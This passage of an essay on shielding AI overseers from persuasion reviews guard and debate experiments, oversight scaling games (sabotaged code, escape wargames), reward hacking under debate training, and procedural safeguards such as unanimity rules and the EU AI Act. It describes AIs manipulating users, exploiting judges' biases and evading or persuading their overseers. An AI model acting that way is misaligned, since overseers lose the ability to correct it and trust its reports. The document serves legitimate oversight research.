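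The study also can't separate the effect of the warden's advice from the effect of its presence. Merely having a security adviser may make people suspicious, whatever the adviser writes. In the simulations, the adversary's success was 23 points lower when the warden explained its concerns than when it could only signal that there was a risk, so the content of the advice strongly affected the models. Nobody has repeated that comparison with people.

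### Recognising manipulation from the text alone

Two later trials support the idea that live help works, but one also shows its greatest weakness. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI with a harmful hidden objective for advice on topics such as managing money. About half of them saw a display that marked and explained the AI's manipulative replies, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's objective than those of the other participants.

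Before each reply, though, the AI wrote down which kind of manipulation it was about to use, if any, and the display read this plan. A real guard would have to detect manipulation from the conversation. Smith and colleagues tried that first, and it failed. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and asked a language model to do the same. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, while the model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11.

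This doesn't refute the parity claim, because Christiano's defender predicts a message's effect on the reader and doesn't need to name the technique. The low agreement between the two people also suggests that many of the replies had no clearly correct label. But most guards built so far are designed to detect techniques, and this result suggests that they could miss a lot. The trial can't show how many false alarms the display would cause, because nobody in it talked to an honest AI.

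Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, did use a guard that worked from the text. In their preregistered trial, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points. One group saw a cartoon dog that barked when a separate model detected steering. This group followed 53.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 71.7% in a group with no help.

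The warnings seem to have worked without making people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages throughout, but 80% never flagged a message meant to steer them, and the group with the dog flagged no more than the others. Compliance was 63.0% in the group that had to answer each warning in writing, which was not clearly different from the other two groups. Each group had only about 30 people, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

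The two trials probably got different results on detection because their persuaders differed. The chatbot in the dog trial followed a script, and two researchers who coded a sample of its messages agreed 91% of the time on whether steering was present. Smith and colleagues had made their AI subtler after early testers noticed the manipulation without help. If subtlety explains the difference, guards that read only the text will work best against obvious persuaders, which people least need protection from.

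### Two AIs before a weaker judge

An AI helper can also argue against the persuader. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, a problem known as scalable oversight. They hoped that it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

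Debate is a second test of the parity claim. The two debaters are usually copies of the same model, so attacker and defender are equally capable. The test is stricter in one respect, because the defender must recognise a misleading argument and also get the judge to see what is wrong with it.

The early evidence was encouraging. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and it helped more when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters on both sides.

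But the honest debater in that experiment had an unusual advantage, because it could show the judge evidence from the hidden text. In later work where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the benefit was smaller and less reliable. An overseer might be in either position. When a safety team reads an AI agent's logs for the first time, a debater could point to the line that matters. But if the team has read every line and still can't tell whether the agent's plan is safe, it needs help interpreting what it has read.

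Two later studies tested debate on people who started with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, even when their prior beliefs were strong. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after a debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 human participants, using ten little-known scientific and technological developments as topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI that argued for one side, the wrong one half the time, left accuracy about the same (51.3% before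 and 48.8% after).

Debate corrected some mistaken judges, as a safeguard should. But two in five still chose the wrong answer after an equally capable AI had argued for the right one in the same number of words. If an evenly matched defender were enough to protect people, far fewer should have chosen wrongly.

AI judges did not benefit consistently. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. This matters because developers would probably use AI to judge most debates, as people can't read millions of them.

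### When equal persuaders favour the truth

The effect of a debate on a judge can be written as a simple product:

odds of a correct verdict = starting odds × advantage of the truth × advantage in rhetoric.

The starting odds reflect what the judge believed before the debate. The truth's advantage is how much easier it is to argue for the correct answer than for the wrong one, given equal skill. The last term is above 1 if the honest side is better at rhetoric and below 1 if the dishonest side is. It equals 1 when the debaters are equally good at rhetoric and use it equally. The debate then moves the judge toward the correct answer only if the truth's advantage is above 1, which equal rhetoric doesn't guarantee.

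In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the odds of a correct answer from 0.70 to 1.36, a factor of about 1.9. This factor is a rough estimate of the truth's advantage on those questions.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured the last term. They had AIs debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's case to exploit a common bias in human judgment, for example by making it longer, while keeping the facts of the story the same. This moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten case, whether or not that side was right. For a judge otherwise evenly split, that multiplies the odds of choosing that side by about 1.4.

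Combining the two results gives a sense of scale, although the tasks were different. If only the dishonest debater used such rhetoric, the judge's odds of being right would be 0.70 × 1.9 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.95, which is a 49% chance. The rhetoric would have cancelled about half of the debate's benefit. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge in a pilot, so an average attempt would probably do less damage.

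An honest debater could use the same tricks and bring the last term back to 1. But then the winner would depend on who was better at exploiting the judge, and a developer who trained AI systems on the verdicts would be training them to exploit judges.

Warning judges about slanted arguments might help. Only 30% of the judges could say afterwards which side had the slanted case, and 48% of them had sided with it, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the slant may not have caused the difference, since judges who already disagreed with a side may have been quicker to find fault with it. Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. That gap is larger than the effect of the rhetoric, and it required no skill from either debater.

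The truth's advantage depends heavily on what the judge already knows. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how well AI systems persuaded people of true and false answers. When people were unsure, true and false answers were equally persuasive. False answers were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. The truth also had a smaller advantage when the persuader was an AI than when it was a human, possibly because AI was more persuasive overall. If so, the advantage could shrink further as AI improves.

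That result is awkward for oversight because people want help from AI mainly on questions they can't answer themselves, and on those questions the truth had no advantage.

Results also depend on what the judge can check. Of the judges in the detective study who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied checking more closely, using AI judges on coding and logic problems. One AI proposed a solution, a second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to verify.

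In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked much less for itself when it had a critic, and tended to summarise what the critic had written. A human overseer with a guard could easily fall into the same habit. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for the same two problems before relying on a guard, by measuring whether it spots errors better than the overseer does and whether the overseer still looks at the evidence when the guard is switched on.

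A single criticism also helped as much as several rounds of argument. If this holds for people, an overseer could hear one objection from a guard and return to the evidence, without sitting through a debate between two expert persuaders.

None of these experiments trained the debaters to debate. Such training could either strengthen debate or teach the debaters to exploit the judge, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found evidence of both. Their team at Google DeepMind, which included Shah, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the model was rewarded only for convincing the judge, it soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, and the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and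 the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

That worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed the problem but made some valid objections harder to explain.

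### As the gap in ability grows

The parity claim is about equals, but people may have to oversee systems much more capable than anything they trust. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as that gap widens. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from escaping oversight, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. In that system, the guard's chance of winning is

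1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)),

where the gap is the opponent's rating in the game minus the guard's. Equal players each win half the time. A guard 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Each model had a rating for each game and a separate rating for general ability, which the researchers took from a public website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They worked out how skill in each game rose with general ability, then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still.

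| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Detect sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the safest largely because a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time. At this gap, debate improves on guessing by less than two percentage points. In the other games, a guard playing at random would almost never win, so even a 10% success rate is better than chance.

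The results also bear on whether better persuaders make debate more dangerous. Debaters' ratings hardly changed as they became more capable, while judges' ratings rose. Debaters' ratings would be expected to stay flat if two equal debaters offset each other, so they give little evidence about one strong persuader facing a weaker guard. The rise in judges' ratings is encouraging for AI judges, which developers can replace with better ones, but a human overseer stays at roughly the same level while the systems under review improve.

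How steep the decline was depended on the task. In the coding game, stronger opponents gained more than stronger guards did, but mostly because their sabotaged programs worked more often. They were no better at hiding the sabotage. Engels and colleagues warn that their games are much simpler than real oversight and that their models were only role-playing deception because a prompt told them to. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are best read as illustrating how fast protection can weaken.

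The decline is also much steeper than in the warden simulations, where weakening the warden raised the adversary's success by only 2.7 points. A warden only has to prompt someone who may be able to work out the right decision, so it doesn't have to win a contest on its own. The less the overseer understands a question, the more the warden has to win on its own, as in the games.

### Evaluators who already believe the AI

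Most debate experiments compare debate with a single adviser who is wrong half the time. Real AI systems are right far more often, which gives people more reason to stop checking them.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, paid 106 people to judge a model's answers to 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". For each question, they read its answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also had the same model's list of suggestions about what to investigate.

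The suggestions made no overall difference. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. Anyone who accepted every answer without reading it would have been right 75% of the time, so weeks of human checking did not improve on the model's accuracy.

Doing research also made people more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was correct. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Nobody was trying to persuade these people, who convinced themselves after seeing one answer from a source they had reason to trust.

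The suggestions were part of the problem. When the model had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A stronger model might well do better, and so might evaluators who knew the subjects. But when a model helps people check its own answers, whatever led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to suggest the wrong checks. A separate guard may avoid this, provided it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first model.

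Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model longer did worse. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else. That is a sensible way to score well on a quiz, but it doesn't protect people from the model's wrong answers to questions they can't answer themselves.

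The researchers knew of no published experiment in which any method of this kind, including debate, had helped human judges do better than they would with a single strong AI that argues for the answer it rates most likely to be correct. An overseer needs a method that passes this test, because a dangerous system could give honest, accurate answers for years and mislead only on the one question that matters. Asking people to commit to a judgment before they hear from the AI is not enough either. Participants in this study had to record their own judgment of each question before they saw the model's answer, and they still grew more confident in its wrong answers.

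## Protecting overseers by procedure

Courts and public bodies dealt with skilled persuaders long before AI existed, mostly through procedures. They restrict who can talk to a decision maker, make people wait, require several people to agree, or settle the rules before anyone starts arguing. These procedures don't depend on recognising a manipulative message, which several of the AI helpers did badly. This casts doubt on premise 5, the claim that only an aligned assistant can protect an overseer from persuasion.

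### Judges and juries

A lawyer can't normally phone a judge to discuss a case in private. The American Bar Association's model code for judges bars communications about a pending case unless both sides can hear them, with a few exceptions for matters such as scheduling. A judge who receives a prohibited communication by mistake must tell both sides what it contained and let them respond. The judge must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that court staff follow the rule.

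The ban ensures that every argument reaches somebody with a motive to answer it. It doesn't reduce the amount of persuasion, and a judge may still sit through weeks of it. An AI regulator could similarly put everything a developer or its model says about a release on a record that outside critics can read. The politician in Rushing's story would have been safer under such a rule, because the adviser would have seen the think tank report and could have replied. The duty to supervise staff matters too, since much of that campaign came through the politician's office.

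The ban only works if human critics can assess a developer's claims without AI. If the claims are too technical for that, the critics will need an AI, and the regulator will again be judging a debate between two AI systems.

Courts protect juries differently, by keeping material away from them. Judges tell jurors not to read about the case or discuss it with outsiders, and in rare cases they house the jury in a hotel and control what reaches it. There is good evidence that outside material affects verdicts. In 1999 Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 44 tests with 5,755 participants and found that people who had seen negative publicity about a defendant were more likely to judge the defendant guilty. This does not show how well housing jurors in a hotel prevents that effect.

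A later analysis by Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence affected jurors' verdicts even after a judge told them to ignore it. If overseers are similar, keeping a message from them is safer than warning them after they have read it. The AI wardens in the trials could only comment on messages the person could already see.

### Waiting

Consumers in the EU can usually cancel an online or doorstep purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. This gives them time to calm down, compare prices and talk to someone the salesperson hasn't met.

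The best evidence that delay changes behaviour comes from handgun sales. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated in 2017 that US laws requiring buyers to wait a few days for a handgun reduced gun homicides by about 17%. The wait probably works by interrupting an impulse, so a similar delay may do less for an overseer who is acting on 40 plausible claims from an AI rather than on impulse.

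The persuasion experiments give a better idea of how long an overseer would have to wait. More than a third of GPT-4o's persuasive effect outlasted a month, but in the debating experiments most of the AI's effect had gone when researchers checked five to ten months later. A two-week wait would therefore leave much of the effect in place, and removing most of it might take too long for a company that releases several models a year.

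The default when the overseer does nothing also matters. A right to cancel helps only people who change their minds and act on it, whereas an approval that lapses unless confirmed makes the overseer reconsider. For the same reason, an institution should delay approvals but never an order to stop. The delay may simply give the persuader more time if it can keep talking to the overseer.

### Rules fixed in advance

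Public buyers often publish how they will score bids before they open any. A bidder can then argue about how well its bid meets the criteria, but it is too late to argue for different criteria. An AI company could likewise decide, before it trains a model, which test results would rule out a release.

Medical research suggests how much it can matter to choose the measure of success in advance. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed 55 large US government-funded trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. The trials had changed in other ways too, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But researchers who could choose their measure of success afterwards may often have persuaded themselves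 that a treatment worked.

Rules set in advance may miss dangers that nobody had thought of when they were written, and someone still has to decide whether a model passed a test. These rules also shift the pressure to whoever can change them or grant an exception. That person may be a better target than the original overseer, because persuading them once could affect every later decision.

One remedy is to stop rule changes from applying to the case that prompted them. Under the US Constitution, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election of representatives. A developer could similarly bar weaker release criteria from applying to a model already under review. A patient persuader could still try to weaken the criteria for the next model, but it would have to act before anyone had a particular release to defend, and critics would have more time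 to notice the attempt.

### Three people who must all agree

Suppose an AI system has a 65% chance of persuading any one overseer to approve a dangerous plan, about the rate at which the adversary got its way in the warden trial when people had no help. If three overseers must all agree before the plan goes ahead, and they react independently, the chance that the AI persuades all three is

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.27.

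This is a big improvement, and it doesn't require anyone to get better at resisting persuasion. But if the AI has a single message that works either on everyone or on no one, the chance remains 0.65, and the second and third overseers add salary costs but no protection.

In real cases, overseers' reactions to the message will fall somewhere between identical and independent. The table assumes that they are identical in some share of cases and independent in the rest.

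| Share of cases in which everyone reacts alike | Chance of persuading all of 3 | Chance of persuading all of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 35% | 14% |
| 50% | 46% | 33% |
| 100% | 65% | 65% |

Going from three overseers to ten greatly reduces the risk in the first row, but much less in the third. However many overseers there are, the risk can't fall below 65% of the share in the first column.

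A single skilled persuader makes this kind of correlation likely. One AI can test a message on simulated versions of all three overseers and revise it until it works on each, whereas three salespeople working separately would make different mistakes. The overseers may also have trained in the same field, read the same report and asked the same assistant to summarise it. Once two of them agree, the third has to argue against two colleagues as well as the AI. Tailoring messages to individuals added very little in the 2025 study, which suggests that one message can work on many different people. However, the study didn't test whether the same people were persuaded each time.

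Even if the overseers react independently, the AI may be able to try again. With two independent attempts at each overseer, its chance of persuading any one of them rises from 65% to 88%, and its chance of persuading all three is 68%. That is slightly higher than its 65% chance of persuading a single overseer whom it can approach only once. Requiring several people to agree therefore works much better alongside a limit on contact.

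The voting rule is just as important. If a majority of the three is enough to approve the plan, the AI's chance of success is 72%, higher than with a single overseer. If the system keeps running unless all three vote to stop it, the AI has to persuade only one of them, and its chance is 96%. When an AI is trying to get a dangerous action approved, extra overseers add protection only if each of them can block the action.

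Requiring unanimity means rejecting more good plans. If each overseer alone would approve 90% of good plans, three independent overseers would all approve only 73% of them. That loss is probably acceptable for a decision that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, but it would be hard to justify for every routine change to an AI system's settings.

An institution could make overseers' reactions more independent by keeping them apart until each has recorded a decision, giving them assistants from different developers, and having one of them work only from the raw logs. A 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues supports keeping them apart. When people answering factual questions could see each other's estimates, their answers became more alike, but the group did not become more accurate.

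### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or biometric identification. *Article 14*, its main provision on oversight, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

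Knowing that an AI can be wrong is fairly weak protection. The participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong, and their checking still added nothing. Automation bias is also only part of the problem. The consultants who questioned GPT-4's recommendations were not over-relying on it at that point, and it responded with more forceful arguments.

Under the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work where it considers the check disproportionate. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The Act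 therefore requires separate checks but doesn't require the two people to have different employers, training or sources of information, so a misleading match could easily fool both.

Two-person checks don't always help, even when nobody is trying to mislead the checkers. In 2020, Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed hospital research and found insufficient evidence that having two people rather than one check a medicine reduced errors in giving it to patients.

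The organisation that uses a high-risk system also has a duty under *Article 26* in the European Commission's text to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Necessary support" might include protection from manipulation, but this is not explicit in the provision.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5 is already in force.

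| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 5's ban on certain manipulative techniques | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same amendment softened the duty to train staff, so employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the delayed standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerned quality management.

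Article 5 approaches the problem from the persuader's side. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
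4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The penalty can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even if nobody intended the manipulation. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings from the people training it, which is very close to the worry about overseers. Another is misdirection, where a system draws attention to some content so that people don't notice the rest.

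An AI that deceived an official into releasing a dangerous model could plausibly meet all four conditions. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, and this one would be harder to apply to an AI that simply made more claims than anyone could check. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the ban may still break other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules.

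Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models can follow a code of practice that always requires them to assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), following it helps a company demonstrate compliance but doesn't conclusively prove it. The duty to assess these risks also falls on whoever makes the potential persuader.

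None of these provisions requires anyone to protect an overseer from persuasion by a third party's AI. Article 14 covers the system under oversight, and Article 5 covers the system doing the manipulating. Article 15, on cybersecurity, comes closest. It requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to change a system's use or output by exploiting its vulnerabilities, but an overseer who can be persuaded probably doesn't count as one. If a rival's chatbot convinced a hospital's staff to ignore a diagnostic system's warnings, the hospital might still have met all its oversight duties. The rival might have broken the law, but fines, like Christiano's deposits, are a weak deterrent to an attacker who doesn't expect to pay.

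### What isolation costs

The main objection to relying on procedures is that most of them reduce overseers' contact with AI, and overseers of advanced systems need that contact. A jury can follow a burglary trial without the defendant's help, but an overseer judging a million lines of code written by an AI system may need that system, or another one, to explain what the code does. If isolation keeps out the explanation along with the manipulation, the overseer is protected but can't judge the code well.

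With an honest explanation and no persuasion, the invented overseer from earlier stops 90% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. Suppose that without any explanation, the overseer stops only 60% of bad plans and 30% of good ones. A good plan is then 1.75 times as likely as a bad one to be approved, compared with 9 times as likely with the honest explanation. By this measure, isolating the overseer is better only if a persuader would otherwise reverse more than 46% of the overseer's correct stops.

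So isolating overseers makes more sense as AI systems become more persuasive. But more capable systems will also do work that is harder to understand without help, which makes an isolated overseer's judgment less valuable. It isn't obvious which effect will be larger.

Isolation doesn't have to be complete, though. Written, delayed or narrow channels can keep some of the information while giving a persuader fewer ways to influence the overseer. A limit on length and speed was enough to remove the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI still made a dozen claims under the limit, but an overseer has a much better chance of checking those than the 37 it made without it.

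The channel between the AI and the overseer can be narrower still. An overseer could write 20 yes-or-no questions before any contact and let the AI answer only those. The AI could lie, but it couldn't flatter the overseer, change the subject or build an argument. Alternatively, the AI could point to lines in a log without commenting on them, and the overseer could read those lines and the ones around them. The AI could still point to the wrong lines, so someone would also have to check a random sample of the log.

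Another advantage of writing over conversation is that other people can read exactly what the overseer will read. An institution could give a developer's written case to one group of outside readers and a version with the key facts reversed to another. If both groups approve the release equally often, the case persuades people whether or not it is true, and the overseer should ignore it. This would be slow and expensive, but it directly tests Armstrong's any-belief condition for that document and doesn't need a guard that can recognise manipulation.

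These channels are much less useful when the overseer doesn't understand the system well enough to write the 20 questions, or can't readily check the reply because a correct explanation takes weeks to follow. In those cases somebody has to talk to an AI at length. An institution can at least have someone else make the decision, and show that person only a written account and the evidence behind it. The person who talked to the AI may still be persuaded and write a misleading account in good faith.

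## When the guard is the strongest persuader

A good guard is likely to be a good persuader. Most of its work is explaining complicated matters to an overseer, and an AI system that can do that can also mislead them. A guard that can predict a message's effect well enough to satisfy the parity claim can also draft ten messages and send the one it expects to work best. The aligned assistant in premise 5 may therefore be the most capable persuader its overseer ever deals with.

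A guard can change an overseer's mind just by withholding reports. Suppose an overseer thinks a system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and ten honest reports arrive, each of which should double the odds of either danger or safety. Six point to danger and four to safety, so the overseer should conclude that danger is four times as likely as safety. If the guard withholds three of the six warnings because they look alarmist, the overseer will conclude that safety is twice as likely as danger, even though nobody has lied and the overseer has reasoned correctly about every report they read.

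### The helpful messiah

In 2018 Alex Zhu, a participant in online debates about alignment, argued that a superintelligent AI could be corrigible in Christiano's sense and still lead people to a terrible outcome. Zhu compared it to a messiah so wise and charismatic that followers gladly do whatever the messiah suggests. The followers would call this leader corrigible because the leader sincerely wants to help, is open about the plan and takes criticism seriously, but they might also drink poison if the leader thought it was a good idea.

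In Zhu's story, a corrigible AI saves the world from self-destruction, cures disease and offers people a better life in a virtual world. Most accept. They ask the AI to improve the virtual world and approve of what it does, until they have all chosen to spend eternity in motionless bliss. The last moral philosopher on Earth then asks the AI to help suffering wild animals. The AI agrees that the people there would have wanted this if they had thought about it in time, but they never did, and now they strongly object to any interruption.

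Zhu thought that a series of suggestions could lead people to a huge range of outcomes, most of them bad, even if they enthusiastically endorsed each suggestion. Arithmetic supports the claim that the range is huge. If a guard chooses between two suggestions 20 times, and the overseer would happily accept either one each time, the guard decides which of more than a million possible sequences the overseer follows.

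Christiano replied that people could reach the same dead end through other technologies, without AI. Zhu largely agreed, but thought AI could make one group far more powerful than everyone else, and that this group might not listen to reasonable people. The overseers of a very capable AI system could easily be such a group.

They also disagreed about whether an AI like this would be corrigible. Christiano said a system that chooses its behaviour for its effect on a person is the central case corrigibility is meant to exclude. The system Christiano had in mind picks the action a person would rate most highly when shown it, regardless of how the action might affect later ratings. Zhu withdrew a claim that such a system would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men, but still thought seeking approval now left open most of what the system might do to people over time. Christiano thought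 "choose the action with the highest expected approval" left nothing open.

Christiano is right about a perfect maximiser, which has a choice only when options tie exactly. But developers train real systems on noisy ratings. If reviewers rate two styles of explanation 8.1 and 8.2 out of 10, and might easily reverse the scores on another day, something other than approval determines which style the system learns. A slight slant in that style, repeated over thousands of explanations, could shift an overseer's views even though the system never aimed to.

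Ryan Carey, who later worked with Everitt on the definition of shutdown instructability, also replied. Carey thought corrigibility would still help a lot, because people could stop a corrigible messiah after the first few deaths. Corrigibility would mean relying more on the human's wisdom than on the AI's. Carey also asked why developers couldn't limit the AI's abilities or confine it to a narrow subject. Zhu came to see this as more workable, but found it hard to imagine an AI that was brilliant at strategy and understood people well enough to be corrigible, yet was not superhumanly persuasive.

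But a guard doesn't have to be a brilliant strategist. In the simulated trials, wardens much weaker than the adversary protected people nearly as well as strong ones did. An institution may therefore be able to use a guard that isn't very persuasive, at least for decisions the overseer can check.

Another comment in the thread gave a more everyday example, in which someone asks an AI to help them survive. The AI reasons that a church would provide a support group, so it converts the user to a religion. The overseer who checks the AI's work sees religious education and lets it pass. The commenter argued that no objective standard separates manipulation from helpful information, so overseers have to apply their own views or guess the user's. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly finds that existing frameworks don't reliably distinguish between beneficial support, legitimate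 persuasion and manipulation.

The same thing could happen to an overseer. Suppose a guard tries to make a safety reviewer harder to manipulate by teaching them to distrust emotional appeals and urgent deadlines. Each lesson is sensible, but a year later a frightened engineer begs the reviewer to stop a release that night, and the reviewer takes the fear and the deadline as signs of manipulation.

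### An honest guard can still be wrong

In 2026 Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, described the related danger that a friendly AI might be extremely persuasive but mistaken about ethics. Nobody has a straightforward way to check answers in moral philosophy, so a developer who wanted to improve an AI's philosophy would probably ask professional philosophers to rate its arguments. That would train the AI to convince philosophers, whether or not it was right.

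Dickens suggested penalising an AI when people approve of an argument that is provably wrong, but thought this probably wouldn't work. Even if it did, the training would have to carry over to questions where nobody can prove an argument wrong. The idea may be more useful as a test, in which developers give a guard false information about cases with known answers and measure how often overseers make mistakes by trusting it.

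Christiano had proposed a different check in the comments on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says it is trying to get the user to believe something, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies, the user can ask related questions until its answers become inconsistent, unless the AI constructs an elaborate set of consistent lies. Christiano hoped that such tests would separate corrigible systems from deceptive ones, with no borderline cases.

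Dai responded by describing a hypothetical AI that has nothing to hide. It tells Christiano that, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, he probably ought to value something he doesn't, and it offers to go through the main arguments on both sides. But it gives too much weight to some kinds of argument, and in making them easy to understand it also makes them very convincing. Christiano could ask it many questions, get honest answers to all of them and still end up convinced of something false.

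Questioning a guard may expose a hidden aim, but it won't necessarily expose poor judgment about what counts as a good reason. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) includes "robust falsifiability" among the conditions for trusting AI systems that shape what people know. An overseer can apply that condition far more easily to a guard's claim about a log file than to the guard's moral judgments.

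### Whom the guard should obey

Armstrong used the example of a loyal valet to illustrate another difficulty. An ageing billionaire asks the valet for the family photo albums to help decide how to divide an estate among several grandnephews. There are too many photos to look through, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by choosing which go on top. In a harder version, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as they would have in their prime, but has a badly mistaken idea of what they were like then. The valet could serve the billionaire as they are now, as they were in their prime, or as they wrongly believe they were.

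Christiano answered that an AI should defer to the current user, because then the user can keep correcting its misunderstandings. Dai pointed out that the AI can also change the user. If it convinces the user of something false, it will defer to the new belief and nothing will restore the old one, so small errors could grow. Christiano accepted that the user's values could change, and wanted the AI to influence them only in ways the user wanted. He also doubted that AI would be unusually disruptive to values. He thought changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries might have altered people's values more, without their endorsement, than aligned AI would.

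This problem is more acute for a guard. Suppose an overseer spends three hours talking to an AI system under review, then orders the guard to switch itself off, saying it has become paranoid and is blocking useful information. Last month, the same overseer told the guard to stay on no matter what anyone said, including the overseer.

If the guard obeys the overseer's latest order, an attacker can defeat it by persuading the overseer to switch it off. If it sticks to an earlier one, the overseer can no longer correct it, even if it has become paranoid. The guard can't easily tell whether its overseer has been manipulated, because a paranoid guard would also think so.

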